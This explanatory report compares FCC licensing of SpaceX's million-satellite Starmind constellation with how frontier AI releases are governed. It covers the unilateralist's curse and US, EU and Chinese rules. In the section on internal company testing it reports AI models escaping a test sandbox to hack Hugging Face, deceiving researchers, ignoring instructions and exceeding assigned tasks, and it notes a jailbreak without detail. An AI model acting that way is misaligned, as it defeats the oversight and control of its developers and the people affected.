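# Satellite megaconstellation licensing and its lessons for governing frontier AI releases

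## Megaconstellations, satellite licences and frontier AI releases: the basics

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio use of American commercial satellites, authorised Elon Musk's SpaceX to deploy up to one million satellites. SpaceX plans to use them as data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), under the name Starmind. The authorisation is the first of its kind in US history, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). The FCC did not need other countries' consent, although the satellites will fly over every country.

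Companies release the most capable AI models in a similar way. One firm decides, usually with the consent of one government at most, and the decision affects people everywhere. States have licensed private companies to use space for decades, so they have had far longer to find out what goes wrong, and the people who govern AI releases can learn from their experience.

A megaconstellation is a system of hundreds to a million satellites run by one operator, usually in low Earth orbit. The top of that range is very recent. *Mega-constellations* (Byers and Boley, 2023) described such systems as having thousands or tens of thousands of satellites.

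### Low Earth orbit and the need for numbers

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. A satellite 550 km up, roughly where SpaceX's broadband system Starlink flies, travels at about 7.6 km a second and circles the planet in a little over an hour and a half. It cannot stay above one country, and someone on the ground has it in view for a few minutes before another satellite must take over the connection.

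Older communications satellites avoid this problem by flying much higher. At 35,786 km, a satellite takes one day to circle the Earth, so one orbiting above the equator appears to stay still in the sky. Three satellites in this "geostationary" orbit can serve nearly all the inhabited world, but the longer signal delay makes video calls awkward in a way that low satellites avoid. According to Orbital Radar, a satellite-tracking site, a signal's round trip takes about 600 milliseconds through a geostationary satellite and 20 to 50 milliseconds through a low one.

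A low satellite gains speed but covers less of the Earth. The share of the Earth's surface in view from a height *h* is *h* / 2(*R* + *h*), where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. That gives 42% from geostationary orbit and 4% from 550 km. The usable patch is smaller still, because a dish needs the satellite well clear of trees and rooftops. If the satellite has to be at least 25 degrees above the horizon, one at 550 km serves about half of one per cent of the globe. An operator would then need some 184 satellites even if their patches fitted together perfectly. Because circular patches have to overlap to cover a sphere, and the satellites are always moving, the practical minimum is several hundred.

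A satellite broadband service needs thousands of satellites once it has customers. Each satellite has a fixed capacity shared by everyone beneath it, and the operator's main way to offer more is to fly more satellites. In July 2026 SpaceX applied to add another 100,000 broadband satellites to Starlink, according to *Beyond Starlink*, York's (2026) survey for the Internet Society of planned systems.

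Data-centre constellations also need many satellites, but to supply electricity rather than to be near users. KSBY's *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centers* (2026) cites Google's figure that solar panels in orbit can generate up to eight times as much electricity as panels on the ground. Sunlight is nearly constant in orbits that follow the line between day and night. Newsweek also lists easy cooling as an advantage, which seems generous. Heat escapes only by radiation in a vacuum, so the satellite has to carry large radiators. The Starmind satellites will be 70 to 75 metres across and will fly between 500 and about 1,000 km up, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Even at that size, one satellite can power only a small fraction of the computing in a large data centre on the ground. Matching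 a single ground site could take thousands, and the total has no obvious ceiling, since it depends on how much computing people will pay for.

### How many satellites there are, and whose

The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell keeps the most widely used public count of satellites. His *Satellite statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages, 2026) lists 17,316 active satellites on 26 November 2026, of which 11,177, almost two thirds, are Starlinks. All the Starlinks fly in the lower part of low Earth orbit, where they make up three quarters of the active satellites. Starlink began launching in 2019 and passed 10,000 satellites in orbit on 17 March 2026, according to a Scientific American report based on McDowell's figures. A complete Starmind would have about 58 times as many satellites as are active today.

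Working satellites make up only half of the objects in orbit. McDowell's catalogue lists 35,163 objects, including 2,073 spent rocket stages and more than 11,000 pieces of debris. Of the debris, 9,166 pieces are in the upper part of low Earth orbit and just 32 are in the lower part. Thin air in the lower part drags fragments down within years, while at 1,000 km they can stay up for centuries. Starlink has so far kept to the lower part, but Starmind's planned altitudes reach well into the upper part.

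Other operators are far behind. Amazon's broadband system, Amazon Leo, passed 400 satellites in orbit on 24 November 2026 after a launch added 36, according to Jewett's *Arianespace Mission Takes Amazon Leo to More than 400 Satellites* (2026). The other figures below are York's, from July 2026.

| System and operator | Country | Satellites launched | Satellites planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink (SpaceX) | US | 12,612 | 34,864 |
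| OneWeb (Eutelsat) | UK and France | 660 | 660, plus 528 in a new system |
| Amazon Leo (Amazon) | US | over 400 in orbit by November | 7,736 |
| Qianfan (Spacesail) | China | 239 | 16,000 |
| Guowang (China SatNet) | China | 216 | 13,952 |
| Rassvet (Bureau 1440) | Russia | about 21 | 318 or 924 |

York's Starlink figure is higher than McDowell's because York counts every satellite launched, including those that have since burned up. Like SpaceX, other American companies want data centres in orbit. York lists plans for 100,000 satellites from Orbital, 88,000 from Starcloud and 51,600 from Blue Origin. McDowell's total for all planned low-orbit systems, which York quotes, is 2,345,078 satellites, many of which may never be built. For now, Starlink's share alone means that one American agency licenses most working satellites.

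### How a radio licence becomes permission to deploy

The FCC's authority over satellites comes from its power to license radio transmissions. An operator has to send its satellites commands and receive data on their position and health, and US law forbids private parties to transmit without an FCC licence. A satellite that cannot communicate with the ground is useless, so no company will spend billions building thousands of them before it has the licence. By assigning frequencies, the FCC therefore ends up deciding which systems fly.

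The FCC's satellite authorizations cover building and launching the spacecraft as well as using radio. Its public notice inviting comment on the Starmind application (FCC, 2026) describes a request for "authority to launch and operate" up to a million satellites. In January 2026 the agency authorized SpaceX to "construct, deploy, and operate" 7,500 more Starlinks (quoted in Pietsch, 2026, *SpaceX Gets FCC Authorization to Advance Starlink System*). The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026) uses much the same wording for a single satellite from Reflect Orbital, a company that wants to reflect sunlight to the ground at night.

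Radio plays a smaller part in Starmind than is usual for a constellation, yet permission for its million satellites depends on a radio licence. The satellites are to pass most of their data by laser, which the FCC does not license. According to Newsweek, the authorisation lets SpaceX use radio to command and control the satellites and to supplement the links between them.

The FCC also sets conditions that have little to do with frequencies. Since 2004 it has required applicants to explain how they will limit debris, and in 2022 it told operators in low Earth orbit to dispose of satellites within five years of the end of their mission, down from an earlier guideline of 25. In July 2026 it replaced much of its satellite rulebook. The FCC release lists new rules on licence terms, the bonds that operators post and the order in which the agency handles applications. The FCC does not license satellites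 that the Defense Department owns, but companies that sell services to the military still need a licence (Breaking Defense, 2026).

A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), licenses commercial rocket launches and mainly checks whether the rocket endangers people and property. It also reviews the payload, except for matters the FCC already regulates. The two agencies' processes can run separately and at the same time. KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing* reported one step from each: the FAA cleared SpaceX's giant Starship rocket to fly from a pad at the Kennedy Space Center, and the FCC accepted for filing the application for the million satellites that Starship would have to carry.

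Internationally, states register and coordinate satellite frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. SpaceX cannot file with the ITU directly, so the United States files on its behalf. The ITU tries to prevent interference between satellite systems and has no power to refuse a launch. The FCC considers American spectrum and debris policy, and the FAA considers launch safety. None of the three decides how many satellites the world as a whole should have.

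### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

States agreed on some general rules for space long before anyone planned a megaconstellation. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds all the main spacefaring countries, and five of its articles bear on private satellites.

Under Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, all states are free to explore and use space without discrimination, but should do so for the benefit of all countries. A state can cite this freedom when it approves a satellite system. Other states can object that the system doesn't benefit all countries, but the benefit clause is so general that it has seldom stopped anyone.

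Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids "national appropriation" of outer space by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means, so no country can own an orbit. Lawyers disagree about whether an operator has in effect appropriated a band of altitudes if it fills the band so densely that others cannot safely operate there. The operator can argue that it claims no title and that its satellites come down after a few years, but rivals can respond that it will replace them.

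The central provision for private companies is Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. It makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private bodies, and requires the "appropriate" state to give them "authorization and continuing supervision". The rule was a Cold War compromise. The Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, the United States wanted companies to be allowed too, and they agreed to allow companies as long as a state was answerable for each one. An FCC licence is therefore part of how the United States meets a treaty duty, which it has long done piecemeal, through whichever licences an activity needs.

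Article VII makes a state liable for the damage an object does to other states and their people if that state launches the object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. Under a further convention of 1972, the launching state pays for damage on the ground and to aircraft in flight regardless of fault, but pays for damage in orbit only if someone was at fault. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive wreckage over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. The convention defines damage as death, injury and loss of property, so it offers little to astronomers when satellites leave streaks across their images.

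Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" to the corresponding interests of others. If a state has reason to believe that an activity planned by it or its nationals could cause harmful interference with other countries' activities in space, it must consult them before going ahead. A state that expects to suffer such interference may also request consultation. The article does not require the states to agree, and it gives none of them a veto.

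Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer at Bond University, told Newsweek that the United States remains responsible for SpaceX's activities under the treaty and owes other states due regard, but that the drafters of space law did not have constellations of this size in mind. He argued that states should not make decisions with global consequences through domestic licensing alone. The treaty does allow this, since it establishes which state other countries can hold responsible but leaves the decision with the state that grants the licence.

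### Frontier models and how developers deploy them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time, so a model that qualifies one year may not the next. The developer holds it as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which are set during training. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

In a hosted release, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and offers the model as a service, so it can change or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. People can then copy them, alter them and remove safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. In internal deployment, the developer uses a model inside the company, for instance to write software or do research, before any release or without one, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

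AI has no counterpart to Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, because no treaty makes a state answerable for whatever its private AI developers do or obliges it to authorise and supervise them. Under general international law, states are expected to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm their neighbours, and some countries have passed AI laws. But a government that never examines a frontier model before its release breaches no treaty duty comparable to the duty to supervise a company's satellite launch.

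## One firm, one licensing state, worldwide effects

Plenty of products spread across the world on one company's decision and do no lasting harm, because people can refuse them or the company can take them back. A unilateral deployment is more worrying. It meets three conditions:

1. One firm decides to go ahead, with the consent of one state at most.
2. The effects fall on people and states that had no say.
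3. Reversing the deployment is slow or impossible.

Economists call a harm or benefit to outsiders an "externality". Every unilateral deployment has externalities, but an ordinary one usually ends when someone deals with its source. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington state. One company had acted under one government's laws, and the American farmers had no say. The two governments went to arbitration, and by 1941 the tribunal had awarded damages and limited the smelter's emissions, so the harm could stop. No tribunal could stop the harm from debris 1,000 km up in this way, or from a model that thousands of people have already copied.

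A race differs from a unilateral deployment because several firms or states hurry for fear that the others will get ahead, and all of them might prefer to go slower if the rest did too. A firm can deploy unilaterally without a rival, and may sincerely believe that everyone will benefit. Racers can be restrained by an agreement to hold back that each can trust, but when a firm acts alone, someone else must have the right to say no. Many real cases involve both problems. Newsweek presented the Starmind approval as part of a race with China, whose state media had announced plans for an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030.

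### From 4,425 satellites to a million

The FCC gave SpaceX its first Starlink licence in March 2018, for 4,425 satellites at altitudes of 1,110 to 1,325 km. In November 2018 it licensed 7,518 more, to fly at about 340 km and use higher radio frequencies. SpaceX later gave up the second system and moved its frequencies to other Starlink satellites.

SpaceX soon wanted lower orbits for its first system too. In 2019 the FCC let it fly 1,584 of the satellites at 550 km. SpaceX then asked to lower the other 2,824 from 1,100–1,300 km to 540–570 km, according to the FCC (2020). Amazon and OneWeb objected that the move would cause radio interference and raise the collision risk. They also argued that SpaceX had changed its plans so often that the FCC should treat the result as a new constellation and review it more strictly. The FCC rejected that argument when it approved the move in April 2021,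 according to techyes' *Fcc approves spacex starlink lower orbits against amazon rival objections*. A licensed company can therefore redesign much of its constellation without having it reviewed as a new one.

In May 2020 SpaceX applied for a second generation of 29,988 satellites. The FCC approved 7,500 of them in December 2022, with conditions, and deferred its decision on the rest. In January 2026 it approved another 7,500, bringing the second-generation total to 15,000 (FCC news release, 2026). It still had not approved almost half of the satellites SpaceX requested. The agency wrote, "We proceed incrementally here" (quoted in SpaceNews, *FCC approves 7,500 additional Starlink satellites*).

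The FCC dropped its caution about satellite numbers before the end of the year. In October 2026 it approved a separate system of 15,000 satellites that connect directly to phones and other devices (SatNews, 2026), and Starmind followed seven weeks later.

| Date | What the FCC approved | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | First Starlink system | 4,425 |
| November 2018 | Second system, which SpaceX later dropped | 7,518 |
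| April 2021 | Lower orbits for 2,824 satellites of the first system | No increase |
| December 2022 | First part of the second generation | 7,500 |
| January 2026 | Another part of the second generation | 7,500 more |
| October 2026 | Direct-to-device system | 15,000 |
| November 2026 | Starmind | Up to 1,000,000 |

The process became quicker as the numbers grew. The FCC took about sixteen months to decide on the first Starlink licence and two and a half years to decide on the first quarter of the second generation, but only ten months to decide on Starmind. The FCC's commissioners adopted the main decisions of 2018, 2021 and 2022 themselves, but its Space Bureau issued the January 2026 grant and the Starmind order under delegated authority.

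The FCC's January grant, *Authorization and Order* (2026), lists the service area as "Global". It also waives limits on the radio power Starlink satellites may produce in frequencies that geostationary satellites use, but only within the United States. Elsewhere, SpaceX must keep to those limits unless the country concerned has authorised different ones. Other countries therefore keep some control over the signals that reach their territory, but none over the satellites passing overhead.

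### The Starmind application and its opponents

SpaceX applied for the million satellites on 30 January 2026. It asked for orbits from 500 to 2,000 km up, in shells up to 50 km thick, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Some would fly in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, and others in sun-synchronous orbits, which pass close to the poles and keep the same angle to the Sun all year.

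According to SatNews's (2026) summary of the application, SpaceX mainly argued that moving AI data centres to orbit would relieve the shortages of power and cooling they face on the ground. The company also called the system a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", a term from a 1964 paper by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev for a civilisation that uses the whole energy output of its star. A million satellites would capture only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, so the FCC can learn more from this claim about Musk's ambitions than about the system's benefits.

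The FCC gave the public 30 days to respond. The American Astronomical Society, the satellite operator Viasat and Amazon's satellite subsidiary, Kuiper Systems, were among those who asked it to reject the application, according to ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). Others wanted a more thorough review. In its *SWF Filing*, the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, acknowledged the importance of American commercial innovation. But it warned that data-centre constellations were a "qualitative shift" in scale and called for "robust technical review", as quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

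SpaceX replied to all the petitions and comments on 16 March in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). According to the Center for Space Environmentalism (2026), a campaign group that filed its own answer a week later, SpaceX dismissed environmental and sustainability concerns as "baseless fearmongering".

On 25 November the FCC approved the system in a 14-page order. It found that the satellites would serve "the public interest" and set aside the environmental and astronomical objections as outside its authority. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that Starmind and its competitors would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence". The satellites will affect other countries too. Canada will be affected early, because the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones (Boucher, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites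 to fly*).

The FCC gave SpaceX less than it wanted, approving only six altitude bands, none above 1,002 km. It accepted SpaceX's debris plan for only the two bands below 600 km, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). SpaceX must file a final plan for the other four, which start at 686 km, before it can use them. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that SpaceX may use its two frequency bands only for backup and emergency control. It can't claim protection from other operators' interference, and it must stop any transmission that demonstrably causes harmful interference.

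Those radio conditions partly address the satellite operators' complaints. The astronomers did worse, because the FCC could refuse to consider their main complaint. The American Astronomical Society responded that the FCC should protect astronomy "in the absence of another licensing agency" that could do so.

### Whether SpaceX can build it

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and author, told the Associated Press that a million data-centre satellites were "a fantasy" and "not going to happen". SpaceX itself warned investors that its plans for AI computing in orbit were technically complex and unproven and might never become commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026).

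Becker's main technical objection is heat. A flat panel at 27°C can radiate at most about 460 watts from each square metre of each face. A satellite running 100 kilowatts of computers therefore needs at least 110 square metres of two-sided panel, before allowing for heat absorbed from the Sun and the Earth. Such a panel would be heavy and expensive, but possible on a satellite 70 metres across. The idea also works on a very small scale. An American start-up, Starcloud, put a single Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025 and trained a small language model on it.

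The number of launches seems a bigger obstacle. Starlink satellites last about five years. If Starmind's lasted as long, SpaceX would have to launch about 550 satellites a day just to keep a million working. At that rate, it would take 23 days to match all the Starlinks that SpaceX had launched by July 2026. The full million therefore looks very unlikely for now, but even a tenth of it would change low Earth orbit, because that would be almost six times as many satellites as are active today.

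### The unilateralist's curse

If one state's approval were enough, too many harmful systems would be approved, even if every state judged such systems carefully and wanted the best for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagined a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one thinks publication would help people develop defences and tells a conference about it.

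The most optimistic person in the story decides for everyone, and that person is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. This problem can arise even when nobody is selfish or stupid. Auctions have a similar problem, the "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose five states can each approve a satellite system that would do more harm than good. Each judges it independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. If one approval is enough, the system stays on the ground only if all five refuse. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of a wrong approval. With ten such states, that chance would rise to 65%.

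If the system needs a majority, at least three of the five have to make the same mistake. The chance that exactly three do is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Adding the chances of four or five mistakes brings the total to about 0.9%. If all five have to approve, the chance falls to 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

Requiring unanimity looks best for harmful systems, but it can block beneficial ones. Suppose each state also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a beneficial system. Because a single refusal is enough, the system would be blocked 41% of the time.

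| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance of approving a harmful system | Chance of refusing a beneficial system |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five | 0.001% | 41% |

Bostrom and his co-authors recognised this opposite error, which arises wherever each member of a group can spoil a project alone. They recommended a "principle of conformity" rather than a veto for everyone. Under this principle, people who could act alone should share their evidence first if they can, then do what the group would choose together, for example by majority vote.

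The benefit of majority rule depends heavily on the states judging independently. If all five rely on the same company's data or the same flawed model of collision risk, they will tend to be right or wrong together. If their judgements are always identical, the chance of a wrong approval is 10% under every rule, the same as with one state. If they share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance is about 25% when one approval is enough and 5% under majority rule. A majority still helps, but far less than the table suggests. An international body that wanted the full benefit would need assessors who each have their own evidence.

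Unlike in the five-state example, only the United States considered the Starmind application, so under the same assumptions the chance of a wrong approval was 10%. The unilateralist's curse applies when several states can each license the same kind of system, as the United States and China now can. Even then, each constellation adds to the harm, whereas in the HIV example a single disclosure causes all of it.

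If most of the benefit goes to the licensing state and most of the harm falls elsewhere, that state may approve the system even if it has assessed the effects correctly. Better evidence won't solve this problem. The people who bear the harm need either a say in the decision or compensation.

### Hosted releases, open weights and internal use

A hosted release usually meets the conditions about consent and effects. One developer decides to release the model, with at most its own government's agreement, and the release affects people who never use the model, such as victims of fraud committed with it.

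A hosted AI model is much easier to withdraw than a satellite constellation. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, and began withdrawing the update three days later. No satellite operator could clear a constellation from orbit that fast. But the company can't undo what people did with the model in the meantime, and a popular model can be hard to withdraw. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days. A hosted release is therefore only partly unilateral at first, and becomes more so as people come to depend on the model.

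An AI model's release can be reversed only while the developer controls the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly, and Meta could no longer reverse the release.

An open-weight release meets all three conditions. One firm can publish the file in an afternoon, anyone in the world can use it, and no court or government can collect the copies. In this last respect it is less reversible than a satellite at 550 km, which falls out of orbit within a few years even if it fails. The unilateralist's curse also applies better to open weights than to constellations. If ten developers could each publish a model with the same dangerous capability, the most optimistic of them decides whether everyone has it.

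Supporters of open weights can fairly answer that publishing a model spreads control over it. A country that runs its own copy doesn't depend on a foreign company to keep it running, whereas a country beneath a foreign satellite constellation gains no control over the constellation. This is a good reason to publish many models, but the decision is still unilateral because the people who would suffer from misuse have no say in it.

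Internal use of a model is harder to classify. The developer may not need any state's consent, and it can switch the model off at once. If the model only drafts memos, hardly anyone outside the company is affected. But a model that writes software for customers, or helps to design its successor, can have effects far outside the company before the company decides to release it. Outsiders can object to a constellation because the operator has to apply for a licence and the satellites are visible, but they can't object to an internal model if they don't know it exists.

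### AI computing in orbit

Starmind connects satellite licensing with AI governance because its satellites are meant to run AI. SpaceX has also owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, since February 2026. SpaceX could therefore train a frontier model, run it on its own satellites and offer it to users worldwide. Other companies also plan to put data centres in orbit. SpacePolicyOnline notes that five of the nine companies on the Secure World Foundation's list of those with such plans are American and will need FCC approval.

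A data centre on the ground needs land, planning permission and a connection to the electricity grid, and the local government can inspect it or shut it down. Szondy describes orbital data centres as a way to "sidestep the physical and regulatory limitations" of sites on Earth. A satellite remains under the jurisdiction of the state that registers it. Only that state can give its operator orders, so other governments lose the influence they would have had as hosts.

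This matters to people who want to govern AI through its hardware. In 2024, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can detect large collections of chips, measure them and keep them from particular users. Putting the chips in orbit would make some of this easier. Anyone with a telescope can count the satellites, and nobody can smuggle out the chips. But inspectors can't visit the satellites, and tracking a satellite doesn't show which model it is running or for whom.

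The FCC did not have to find out what the satellites' computers would be used for. It examined the frequencies and the debris plan, and neither depends on whether the computers are forecasting the weather or training a frontier model. Even its power to ask about debris depends on the satellites' backup radio, since lasers need no licence. A future operator that had no backup radio and sent everything by laser through someone else's licensed satellites might not need the FCC's permission.

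## Who can stop a frontier AI release

An American company needs a licence to launch a satellite but not to release a frontier model. Usually only the developer has a clear right to stop a release. In 2026 the US government began to delay releases anyway, through export controls and informal requests.

A release typically goes through five steps. The developer tests the model, compares the results with its own safety framework, may choose to let government experts test it, releases it, and reports serious incidents afterwards.

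### Inside the company

While a company is testing a new model, its managers can stop the release for any reason. Testers try to get the model to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and check whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. Testing itself carries some risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing it and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Rep. Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*.

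The company then applies its safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards required before release. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, management decides, and the board can overrule management.

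The company writes these rules itself and can change them. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate.

Even so, a developer sometimes decides not to release a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to release it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in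 *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

The decision shows that a developer will give up a release for safety when the sacrifice is moderate. OpenAI already had a strong product on sale, GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company with no recent model and a rival ahead of it would find the decision much harder. If OpenAI had set a slightly lower safety standard, no American regulator would have had clear authority to object. OpenAI also remained free to use GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

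SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House more internal checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the voluntary accord they signed in September, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December they agreed on deadlines with the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Each company is to form a team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its technical controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

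None of the December commitments lets an auditor block a release. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation.

### Voluntary testing by the government

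In May 2026, leading American developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, oversees the group that runs the tests, which cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The government did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what it would do about a bad result, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

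President Trump expanded this arrangement with an executive order on 2 June. Developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency runs classified tests of what the model can do. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, so under its terms the government can object to a release but can't forbid it.

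Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law to send Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that Anthropic took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, Anthropic found the restriction so complex to enforce that it saw no alternative to shutting the models down for everyone.

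The export controls came after Amazon reported a way to "jailbreak" an Anthropic model, or get past its safeguards. Industry and government had no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak was. A source told Axios that such a scale might have made the controls unnecessary (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile".

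OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while the restrictions were in force. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the administration asked the company to stagger the release, with customers approved one at a time. On 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

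*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that these steps together amount to licensing. The events of June and July support that view. OpenAI had no legal duty to delay GPT-5.6, but it had just seen the government force a rival's best models offline, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order.

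The government finalised its testing framework in early August but did not publish the text, the tests or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't say exactly what the government now asks for. People who might object to a frontier model also have no equivalent of the public comment period the FCC held on Starmind.

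### The laws in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. If they change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

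California doesn't decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Its attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a company breaks its own framework. A company with a weak framework can comply with the law and still release a dangerous model. But the law makes it harder for companies to promise strict safeguards in public and then quietly abandon them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

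After release, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. But the law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, so a company may not have to report deception it finds this way. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

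New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul and the legislature removed that prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that in both states, a catastrophic risk has to involve death, injury or damage from a "single incident".

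No general federal law requires developers to report incidents, but they face federal pressure to do so. In October the Super Intelligence Force told them to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

**European Union.** The AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers of open-weight models above the threshold have the same duties.

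The EU AI Act doesn't require the European Commission's approval before release, but the Commission can act afterwards without going to court first. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A recall works well for a hosted model but not for published weights. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

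Among these governments, China comes closest to licensing AI the way countries license satellites. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies have to prepare at least 2,000 questions to test the content a model generates, and at least 90% of the sampled answers have to be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of questions from a separate list of questions it should not answer.

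Regulators gradually began withholding registration until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values", according to the James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank. That turned registration into a licence in practice. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad, so they do more to protect the government's control over public information than to protect the world from a dangerous model.

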